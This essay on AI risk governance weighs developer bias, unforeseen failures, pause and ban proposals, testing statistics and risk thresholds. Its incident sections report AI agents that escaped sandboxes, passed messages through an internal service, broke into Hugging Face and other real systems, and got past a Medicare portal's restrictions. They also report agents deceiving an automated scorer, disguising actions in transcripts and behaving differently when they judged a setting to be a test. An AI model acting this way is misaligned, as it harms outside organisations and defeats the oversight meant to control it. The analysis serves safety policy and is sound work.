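METR also ran its own assessment, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment found that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). During the same period, METR agreed with Anthropic that a persistent rogue deployment of Opus 4.6 inside the company contributed little to the risk of catastrophe. Both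 can be true, because a minimal rogue deployment need not last or do much damage. But someone who had read only that the risk was "very low" might not have expected agents to be capable of starting one.

This is thin evidence of bias. Nearly all of it comes from one reviewer and one developer, and a developer that invites review may well be more careful than one that doesn't. METR mostly checked Anthropic's argument using material Anthropic supplied, so its agreement is not fully independent. Such review is also not routine. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August risk report but had not.

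A more basic difficulty is that there are no outcomes to compare with the estimates. Behn and colleagues could count defaults, but if a developer rates a catastrophe as very unlikely and it doesn't happen, outsiders learn almost nothing about the developer's judgement. METR complained that Anthropic's report contained few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. Developers could make such predictions, with probabilities, about more frequent events too, such as how often agents will get around their restrictions in the next three months. After a year or two, outsiders could check whether the developers' errors tended to be optimistic.

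### Could developers be exaggerating the danger?

Some critics suspect that developers overstate the danger instead. Talk of danger may be partly marketing, as Virkkunen suggested, because a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, argues that Amodei's call to slow down could be an attempt to prevent government regulation. Outsiders can't easily test either suspicion.

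People who worry about AI risks can overestimate them. For example, the people surveyed about the biology trial expected far more novices to succeed with LLMs than did. But they were not judging their own products, so their error is weak evidence about whether developers are too optimistic about theirs.

A company can also exaggerate the danger of AI in general while underrating the risk from its own model. It may believe, or want others to believe, that the technology is very dangerous but its safeguards are good enough. For example, when OpenAI released Astra, it could have been too cautious in classifying the model as Critical and still too confident in the safeguards. Ramos concludes that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones assessing its risks, which follows whichever way their statements are biased.

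Reputation and liability do give developers reasons to be cautious. After a serious accident, a company could lose customers and face lawsuits and fines, and a developer that has just listed its shares also has to answer to investors. These pressures probably work best for harms that people can trace to the company and that it could afford to pay for. In the worst accidents, other people's losses could far exceed everything the company has to lose.

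The German banks' reports were also inaccurate, even though the banks stood to lose money when borrowers defaulted. They seem to have protected themselves by charging more interest while reporting low risks to the supervisor. A developer could likewise be more realistic in private than in its risk reports. An outside evaluator would therefore learn more by also checking how the company treats the model internally, such as which systems it lets the model use and how closely it monitors the model's work.

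## Can anyone foresee the failures that matter?

An unbiased developer can still miss a danger. Sometimes it misjudges a risk it knows about, for instance by trusting a barrier that turns out to be weak. Sometimes nobody has thought of the risk at all. Better evidence can correct the first kind of mistake, but nobody gathers evidence about a risk they haven't thought of. The incidents behind several of the 2026 pauses involved both problems, and the developers were often slow to notice them.

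### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on sandboxes to contain them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had considered that agents might get online without permission and had built network controls to prevent it. It expected the controls to hold and the agents to work separately.

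It was wrong on both counts. During six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages through an internal service that supplied them with software (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

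Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete properly. They had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never set up such a check. This failure would have been hard to foresee when drawing up a list of risks.

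But OpenAI had several warnings:

- On 8 May, an agent in training tried to get around its internet restrictions and failed.
- By 26 May, agents had got online through the internal service. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message system and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the cybersecurity tests but advised that the run did not have to stop.
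- On 5 July, after the internal service had crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They closed the gaps they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents got online again by a different route. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned activity inside its own systems, and OpenAI connected that activity to the break-in the next day. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned the truth when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that it already had.

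An escape from the sandbox was therefore a listed risk that had been misjudged, while large-scale cooperation between agents was closer to an unlisted one. OpenAI calls the cooperation unexpected, but someone at the company had seen signs of it by the end of May. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp its significance. During those weeks, the problem was less a lack of foresight than a failure to pass on and act on what staff had already seen.

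The general type of failure was not new either. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Break-ins that took months to find

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest of these runs dated from April.

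Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

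Both companies misjudged the risk in an ordinary way, by relying on a barrier that neither had checked properly. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in its logs for up to about three months, but nobody had looked for it.

In the third case, which required no escape, OpenAI asked an agent in June to research medical spending online as part of an internal evaluation. When an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and ministers called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

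TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June and its discovery to 11 August, during OpenAI's wider review after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the last month of that delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

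| Incident | What the developer expected | What happened | Who noticed first | How long the developer took to find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Separate agents in a closed test environment | About 700 agents joined an attack on a real company | Hugging Face | 9 days from the start of the break-in |
| Three organisations, from April | A simulation without internet access | Claude models broke into real systems | Anthropic, once it searched its logs | Roughly 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest case |
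| Medicare portal, June | Online research into medical spending | An agent got past restrictions and retrieved non-public files | OpenAI, in a later review | 54 days |

These cases probably overstate the share of failures that someone could have foreseen. OpenAI and Anthropic found the break-ins in their logs because they knew what to search for after Hugging Face. A kind of failure that nobody has imagined is harder to search for, so it is less likely to appear in a table like this.

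### Drawing up a list of risks

Other industries have methods for finding risks before they cause harm. In one, engineers go through a process part by part and ask what would happen if there were more of something than intended, or less, or none. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such methods suit bounded, predictable systems and are hard to apply to general-purpose models. Databases of past incidents don't solve this problem, because they rely largely on voluntary reports and can't include unprecedented events. Ready-made lists of AI risks help, but they can look complete when they aren't.

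Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers' frameworks focus on what a model can do and give less systematic attention to how people set it up and what it can reach. Setup and access were a large part of the problem at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the model that did most of the damage was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. The more damaging model's access to a shared service mattered at least as much as its size.

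### Why tests miss abilities and conduct

Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. They may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will. In OpenAI's figures, agents were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message system the longer they could work on a problem, so a shorter test might have shown nothing wrong.

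A model's behaviour also depends on its set-up. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it, and found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could cut the rate of attacks more than a hundredfold. That is good for customers, but it also means that OpenAI would have learned very little from testing the finished product about how the same model behaves in its research clusters.

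Rare behaviour is hard to catch in any test. Anthropic's six bad runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. If every run had the same independent chance of going wrong, a test of 1,000 runs would have only about a 4% chance of including a bad run. Four of the six came from a single scenario, so a test that omitted that scenario would have had an even smaller chance. Most tests also examine one model at a time, as Ziosi and colleagues note, so they are unlikely to reveal what hundreds of agents will do together.

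A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, as METR worried that Opus 4.6 might. In Anthropic's incidents, the models instead mistook real systems for part of a test. Mythos 5 reasoned early in its run that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while a newer internal model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. Still, if a model's conduct depends this much on whether it thinks the situation is real, good conduct in a test is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

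Developers try to get round this by monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI says the agents in the July tests wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had previously focused this monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents and applied it much less to research and testing.

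The method works only if models write down what they are really doing. Anthropic discovered in the spring that it had accidentally trained on written reasoning, the sort of mistake that could make models less likely to do so. The record of a model's actions may not be reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both could be right if they were looking at different records, but Wijk and colleagues' account is a reason not to rely on one kind of log.

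Wijk and colleagues also had over a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

A developer may respond to all this by estimating the risk as carefully as it can. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that even a careful estimate leaves something out. If a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the risk if the report's argument is sound. The real risk also has to include the chance that it isn't:

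P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a developer calculates that a release has a 1 in a million risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000.

- The argument is sound: 99% × 1 in a million = 0.99 in a million.
- The argument is flawed: 1% × 1 in 1,000 = 10 in a million.

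The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the developer's figure, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the developer has made a mistake.

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a minimum for the share of papers that are flawed, because many flawed papers aren't bad enough to retract. An error rate of 1% seems too low for arguments about AI. METR found significant issues in most of Anthropic's main arguments about Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's safety case for its September training run relied on a false assumption about internet access.

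Physicists have made such mistakes as well. An influential analysis put the risk that a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the US would create a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis was supposed to measure. The accelerator had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in the argument. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

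The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is the closest parallel to an unlisted risk among the examples Ord and colleagues give. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a fisherman. The designers understood the underlying physics and knew how much was at stake, but any safety margin they had calculated from that model would also have left out the lithium's contribution.

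Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, a flaw in the argument behind it is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because almost any other value is higher. They say this reasoning would not forbid everything. Nobody can suggest a plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, for example, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it. After the summer of 2026, it is harder to say that nobody can suggest how an AI agent might cause serious damage.

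A tougher problem is estimating the numbers. Nobody knows how dangerous a release would be if the safety argument failed, and Ord and colleagues concede that this is the hardest term to estimate. The 1 in 1,000 in the example is invented. But a developer that quotes 1 in a million and ignores the second term is treating that term as zero, which is much harder to defend.

Ord and colleagues also allow for the chance that their own argument is wrong. In the example above, suppose there is a 90% chance that the correction is wrong and the developer's figure is right. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11, or 2 in a million, still double the developer's figure.

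### What follows for safety margins

Suppose the accepted limit is 5 in a million. A developer with a calculated risk of 1 in a million appears to have a fivefold margin, but the risk is more than twice the limit once the chance of a flaw is included. Even multiplying the estimate by ten would slightly understate the risk.

Refining the calculation doesn't help much. If the developer got its figure down to 1 in a billion by the same reasoning, the total would still be about 10 in a million. The size of the margin should therefore depend on how much the argument can be trusted. Ord and colleagues similarly write that conservative estimates are not enough, since an estimate can use the most pessimistic values for everything in the model and still rest on the wrong model. The margin in the EU's Code of Practice must allow for errors in the assessment, arguably including errors of this kind.

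The developer in the example could meet the limit in two ways. It could have the argument checked until the chance of a serious flaw was below about 0.4%, or it could limit the damage if the argument fails, reducing the risk in that case from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,500. Limiting the damage can also work against risks that nobody has listed. For example, an agent with no route to the internet can't attack a stranger's website, whatever leads it to try.

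A second argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the risk is 1 in a million as long as either argument holds, the total falls to about 1.1 in a million. But independence is hard to achieve. An outside reviewer who works from the developer's own data may repeat its mistakes. At OpenAI, the agents used the same internal service both to communicate and to get online. OpenAI now wants separate controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack, so that a single failure can't defeat them all.

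This matters most when someone claims that a risk is tiny. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed gave a median probability of 0.3% for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Adding 10 in a million would raise that to 0.301%, too small a difference to matter. A developer that already admits to a substantial risk needs to reduce it, and a better theory of error would be of little help.

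### Outsiders missed them too

These cases do not show that somebody other than the developer should decide, because the outsiders mostly saw no more than the developers did. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's own systems did not detect the breach of the Medicare portal, and that a government inquiry will examine why.

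Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the government was also slow after OpenAI warned it. OpenAI sent the warning to a mailbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

Courts would have the same difficulty with risk estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which cites *Probing the Improbable*, discusses how judges should treat experiments with a very small calculated chance of disaster. It mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. A judge can't check a figure like that, and neither can most regulators. They can ask how likely it is that the people who produced it are wrong, but a careful developer can ask that too.

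Hugging Face is the exception, since it detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew about it. That is a good reason to have more people watching and to make companies share what they find, as Anthropic's search after OpenAI's disclosure also suggests. But Hugging Face's detection doesn't show that a regulator would have foreseen the attack. An official who reviewed OpenAI's test plan in June would probably have read that the agents were in a closed environment, and would have had little reason to ask what they might do as a group.

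The limits of foresight therefore support caution more directly than they support changing who decides. Wider safety margins, tighter limits on what models can access and a readiness to stop early would help whoever is in charge. The case for having someone other than the developer decide is stronger for the decisions OpenAI made after the warnings arrived. On 27 June, its staff knew that agents under test were misusing an internal service, and they let the run continue. Stopping it required no prediction, and someone with no stake in the results might have done so.

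## What would a rule to stop whenever uncertainty remains demand?

Someone who trusts neither developers' judgement nor their foresight could favour halting frontier development by default until there is good evidence that it is safe. Some advocates of this approach want a ban now. Others would wait until a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, or until it fails a test and every developer can pause together. The difference matters most when a test is inconclusive, because a pause that requires a failed test may never begin.

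### A standing ban

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Superintelligence here means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft has four main restrictions:

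- It prohibits new training runs above 10^24 operations, and further training of existing models above 10^23.
- New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations require approval and monitoring, and developers may use only approved methods.
- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.
- Researchers may not work on methods that advance towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify.

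People could keep using today's models. The limit applies to the size of a training run, so nobody has to show that a particular model is dangerous. It is set at 10^24 floating-point operations, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and treat this as a reason to set the limit low.

A fixed limit on training computation would get weaker as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. After three years at that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations could match one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. They would therefore restrict research too, although they concede that this is normally a bad idea.

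The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which either could block a change. If they disagreed about lifting the ban, it would presumably stay in force. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for lifting it open, but suggest a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. They expect this could take decades.

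Scher and colleagues want to stop now because researchers can't reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments also have to control every computer that could run it, which is much more intrusive than controlling training. The argument also relies on a rough estimate of a 10% chance of extinction. Scher and colleagues say that many experts accept this estimate and that no government should accept such a risk. The estimate comes from surveys and personal judgments, and nobody can check it.

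Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had already drafted a global moratorium in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Scholefield, Martin and Barten reviewed such proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and found that the threshold for regulation ranged from 10^21 operations, in Miotti and Wasil's draft, to 10^25. The highest threshold is ten thousand times the lowest, so using a number in place of a judgement about danger still leaves a lot of judgement in choosing it.

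In September 2026, legislators on both sides of the Atlantic proposed national bans. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the ban as permanent and the pause as temporary. The pause would end once a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models, even if no one had learned more about the risk.

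Their definition of superintelligence includes any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Someone could argue that models already on sale meet that definition. Breaking the ban could mean up to 20 years in prison, so a vague boundary would be a serious problem.

Sanders had already proposed a halt to building new data centres in a draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). According to Gizmodo, the halt would last until Congress passed laws on several matters, including electricity prices, lost jobs and government approval of AI systems before release. It would therefore continue even if there were perfect evidence that a model was safe.

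The British bill introduced by the MP Alex Sobel defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). An official with inconclusive test results could not tell whether a model met this definition. The power to restrict "precursors" to superintelligence is probably more useful. It appears in the *UK ASI Security Bill*, the text that the campaign group ControlAI drafted for Sobel. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government called a ban the wrong approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

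### A pause that waits for a trigger

Under a conditional pause, regulators define a dangerous level of ability in advance, with some room for error. Development continues until a model reaches that level, then stops until the developer shows that the risk will not arise. For example, development could stop once a model completes, with 80% reliability, 80% of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers and keep running.

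Supporters of a conditional pause argue that a later pause would be more useful, because safety researchers would have stronger models to study and governments would be willing to pause for longer once the danger was easier to see. They also expect a conditional pause to attract wider support, since nobody would have to give up anything they are already doing. An immediate ban is simpler and harder to game, but they think a low enough trigger would remove most of the risk of stopping too late.

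Advocates of a ban argue that nobody can write a clear criterion for "too dangerous", partly because it involves value judgements and partly because models gain abilities unpredictably. They want a limit on very large models until there is a regulator that can assess them. Opponents of a ban answer that a size limit is also a criterion for "too dangerous", only a cruder one. Some ban advocates add that treaties take years to negotiate, so it would be too late to start once the danger is clearer. But governments could just as well negotiate a conditional pause in advance.

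They disagree most about whether it is safe to train a model first and assess it afterwards. In the summer of 2026, models under test attacked real companies, which supports Scher and colleagues' case for stopping before training. But the damage was limited, and the developers used what they learned to improve their safeguards, which supports assessing models after training. The prediction that clearer danger would make people more willing to pause has only partly come true. Several governments and companies now discuss slowing down, but Anthropic dropped its firmest pledge in 2026.

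A conditional pause sets a strict standard for restarting development but not for stopping it. The pause begins only once somebody shows that a model has reached the trigger, so development continues if the tests are inconclusive. Regulators could fix this weakness by applying a rule-out standard to the trigger as well, which would make the pause start much sooner.

Alaga and Schuett proposed an industry-wide version in *Coordinated Pausing*. When one developer's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses some of its work. Other developers are told and pause related work too. Developers resume when they meet certain safety thresholds. This addresses the fear of falling behind rivals. If such a scheme had covered escapes from test environments, OpenAI's discovery on 20 September could have led Anthropic to pause similar work.

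Alaga and Schuett discuss four forms of pausing, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to pause. They consider competition law a major obstacle, since rivals that agree to hold back products may be breaking it.

| Proposal | What triggers the stop? | What ends it? | Who judges? | What happens after an inconclusive test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty, by Scher and colleagues | The size of a training run, or banned research | Solved alignment problems and strong controls, perhaps after decades | A council of the US and China, with a technical body | The ban continues |
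| Pause in the bill by Sanders and Casar | Passage of the law | A working agency with rules and model reviews | Congress, then the agency | The pause continues until the agency is ready; after that, its rules decide |
| Conditional pause | A model reaches a set level of ability | Evidence that the risk will not arise | A regulator, using standard tests | Development continues, unless the trigger has a rule-out standard |
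| Treaty by Scholefield and colleagues | An audit of a large model finds unacceptable risk | Risk that the auditors accept | A network of national AI safety institutes | Unclear: it depends on who bears the burden of proof |
| *Coordinated Pausing* | One developer's model fails a set of tests | Agreed safety thresholds | Developers, a shared auditor or the state, depending on the form | Development continues, unless an unclear result counts as a failure |

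### How much testing would be enough?

No amount of testing removes uncertainty altogether. Suppose a model completes n test runs without a failure, and each run independently has the same chance p of failing. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
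- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

If a model completes n test runs without a failure, the statistical "rule of three" puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. To show that it is below 1 in a million, a developer needs about 3 million clean runs. More clean runs lower the bound but never bring it to zero, so a rule that literally required "no uncertainty" would forbid every model forever.

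The rule becomes workable when it names a tolerated risk and a required confidence. For instance, it could require stopping unless the evidence shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in a million. Meeting that standard takes about 3 million runs without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99% increases this to about 4.6 million, while making the tolerated risk ten times smaller multiplies the number of runs by ten. The amount of testing therefore depends much more on the tolerated risk than on the required confidence.

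Actual test programmes are far smaller. If Anthropic had found no break-ins in its 141,006 runs, the upper bound on the break-in rate would still have been about 1 in 47,000.

The acceptable risk per task also depends on how often people use the model. Suppose a government tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of some disaster, and agents carry out a million relevant tasks a year. The chance per task then has to be below about 1 in a billion, and showing that would take 3 billion runs without a failure. The US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours poses the same problem, since a single aircraft would need more than 300,000 years to fly the hours needed. Aircraft engineers instead combine data on individual parts with an analysis of the design. AI developers can't do this for the model itself, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known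 failure rates.

Many advocates of a stop don't say how much risk they would tolerate. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, calls for a halt until scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Hunt doesn't specify how sure scientists and the public would have to be or how to measure their agreement.

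A rule also has to specify what the evidence must prove. Stelling and colleagues object that OpenAI's 2025 promise to halt required the company only to specify safeguards, not to show that they were sufficient. They also point out that the halt starts only after a model has passed the threshold, when it may already be dangerous.

Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over who should bear the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need convincing evidence of danger before they intervene, and suggests designing tests that would provide it, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil instead want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". The biology trial of 2025 was close to what Righetti suggested, but its result was unclear, so a decision based on it would still depend on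 who bore the burden of proof.

### Why three million runs may count for much less

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, but test runs of one model resemble each other. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 scenarios 1,000 times each. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 3 million runs provide no more information than 3,000 independent runs would, and the bound is 1 in 1,000. Even if the correlation between repeats were only 0.1, the standard formula for clustered samples would make the 3 million runs equivalent to about 30,000 independent ones. Most of the runs in which Anthropic found break-ins came from a single scenario, so such clustering does happen.

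The runs also have to represent real use. Testers choose scenarios they can think of, while customers bring new tasks, tools and data. Someone who wants to misuse a model will search for the one request in a million that gets past its safeguards, then repeat it. A model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them. When the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools, the old record describes a slightly different system.

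Tests for catastrophic harm leave a further gap. Testers cannot let the catastrophe happen, so they measure substitutes, and someone has to explain what those results show about the actual harm. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function". A developer with a perfect test record would still need to argue that the tests were the right ones.

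### What else could a developer show?

A safety case can combine several kinds of evidence, which greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose an agent can do serious harm only if it attempts something harmful, the monitoring misses the attempt, and the barriers around it fail. If the chances of these are below 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 respectively, the combined chance is below 1 in a million. About 4,500 trials without a failure, divided among the three, would support that limit with 95% confidence. Testing the whole system at once would take 3 million.

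Multiplying the chances works only if each later estimate still holds after the earlier defences have failed. An agent clever enough to attempt an attack may also be better than average at hiding it. Developers would therefore have to test the monitoring on models that are really trying to evade it, and the barriers on agents that already have some access. Defences can also share a weak point, as OpenAI's did in July, and multiplying their chances of failure would then greatly understate the risk.

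The strongest argument that a model is safe, when developers can make it, is that the model is too weak to do the harm in question. Righetti notes that a model that can't pass a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect. This argument depends on testers drawing out the model's full ability, and it no longer helps much in biology.

A developer can also limit exposure by giving a model to 1,000 supervised users instead of 100 million. This leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong and lets the developer withdraw the model quickly. Examining the model's internal workings could reveal dangerous aims that don't show in its behaviour. But no established method turns such findings into a failure rate, so they are more useful for raising doubts than for proving safety.

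### Would the stop ever end?

An obvious objection is that a strict rule amounts to a permanent ban, because nobody can produce the evidence it requires. Some advocates largely accept this. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction, although he wants other AI development to continue. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues for prohibition on the grounds that "there is no technical solution in sight". Scher and colleagues are less absolute, and think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last much longer in case alignment turns out to be very hard.

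Whether a stop can end depends on what people can learn during it. In the mathematical model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the hazard falls exponentially during a pause as safety research adds protection. To keep the hazard below a set ceiling and still meet a deadline, the pause has to start before the hazard passes the ceiling, last long enough to keep the hazard below it once development resumes, and finish within the developer's lead.

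In a simplified version of the model, if research halves the hazard every six months and resuming at once would take it to four times the ceiling, the pause has to last a year. If research doesn't reduce the hazard, no pause is long enough. Miotti's claim that slowing down does nothing is therefore right only if safety research makes no useful progress in the extra time. We can't tell from the model whether it would make progress, and the model assumes that someone can measure the hazard, which is the original difficulty.

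Supporters of mandatory safety standards are more hopeful. They argue that if a good safety case would end the stop, the developer has a strong reason to produce one. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power did not have mature safety science when regulation began, and the requirement to prove safety helped create it. AI developers spend a small share of their research budgets on safety, so they could spend much more.

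A rule that sets a tolerated level of risk works only if a developer can realistically meet it. If the limit is 1 in a billion, the possibility of a flaw in the safety argument is probably enough to exceed it, so the rule would be a ban in practice. A limit of 1 in 10,000 might be achievable with several independent defences. Whether people should accept a risk that high depends on the harm and on what they would lose through delay.

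The developer must also be able to end the stop through its own work. Under MIRI's treaty, a company with an excellent safety case would still have to wait for the United States and China to agree, and it couldn't legally train the larger models it might want to test its methods on. It would have little reason to pay for the research, so governments would probably have to fund it. A conditional pause gives the company a much stronger incentive to do the research, but also a reason to make its evidence look better than it is, as the German banks had.

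## How should a wrongful stop be weighed against a wrongful go-ahead?

A rule that halts development until the risk is low enough needs a figure for "low enough". One way to set that figure is to compare what people would lose from a wrongful stop with what they would lose from a wrongful go-ahead.

Suppose that going ahead brings a benefit B, and that with probability p it also leads to a disaster costing L. On average, going ahead is worth B − pL, and stopping is worth nothing. Stopping is therefore better when pL is greater than B, i.e. when:

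p > B/L

The dollar figures in this section are invented to show how the calculation works. If a release is worth $2 billion to society and the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the threshold is 2/1,000, or 0.2%. Society should stop the release if the probability of disaster is above that threshold, even though the model would very probably do no harm. A benefit twice as large would double the threshold, and a loss ten times as large would cut it to a tenth.

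The formula treats a 0.2% chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $2 billion. Many people would find the gamble worse, and regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill several people at once. But regulators have no agreed limit that could be adopted here. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries and countries in which the acceptable annual likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

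### Private and social losses

Now suppose the developer gains $1 billion from the release, with the rest of the benefit going to its customers and others. The company is worth $50 billion, so it can lose no more than that. Its threshold is therefore 1/50, or 2%, ten times as high as society's. At a risk of 1%, the developer has an expected net gain of $0.5 billion, while society as a whole has an expected net loss of $8 billion. This gap exists even if the developer estimates the risk perfectly, and any optimistic bias would widen it.

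For smaller accidents, the developer's threshold is lower than society's. If the worst outcome costs $40 billion, society's threshold is 5% and the developer's is 2.5%, because the developer pays for the whole loss but gets only half the benefit. With these figures, the developer is too cautious about disasters that cost less than $100 billion and not cautious enough about larger ones. A company's careful record with ordinary accidents is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a catastrophe.

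A larger fine after the disaster would not help, since the company would have no money left to pay it. A charge of $0.9 billion for going ahead would lower the developer's threshold to society's 0.2%, but a regulator would have to know both the developer's gain and the size of the possible loss to set the charge correctly.

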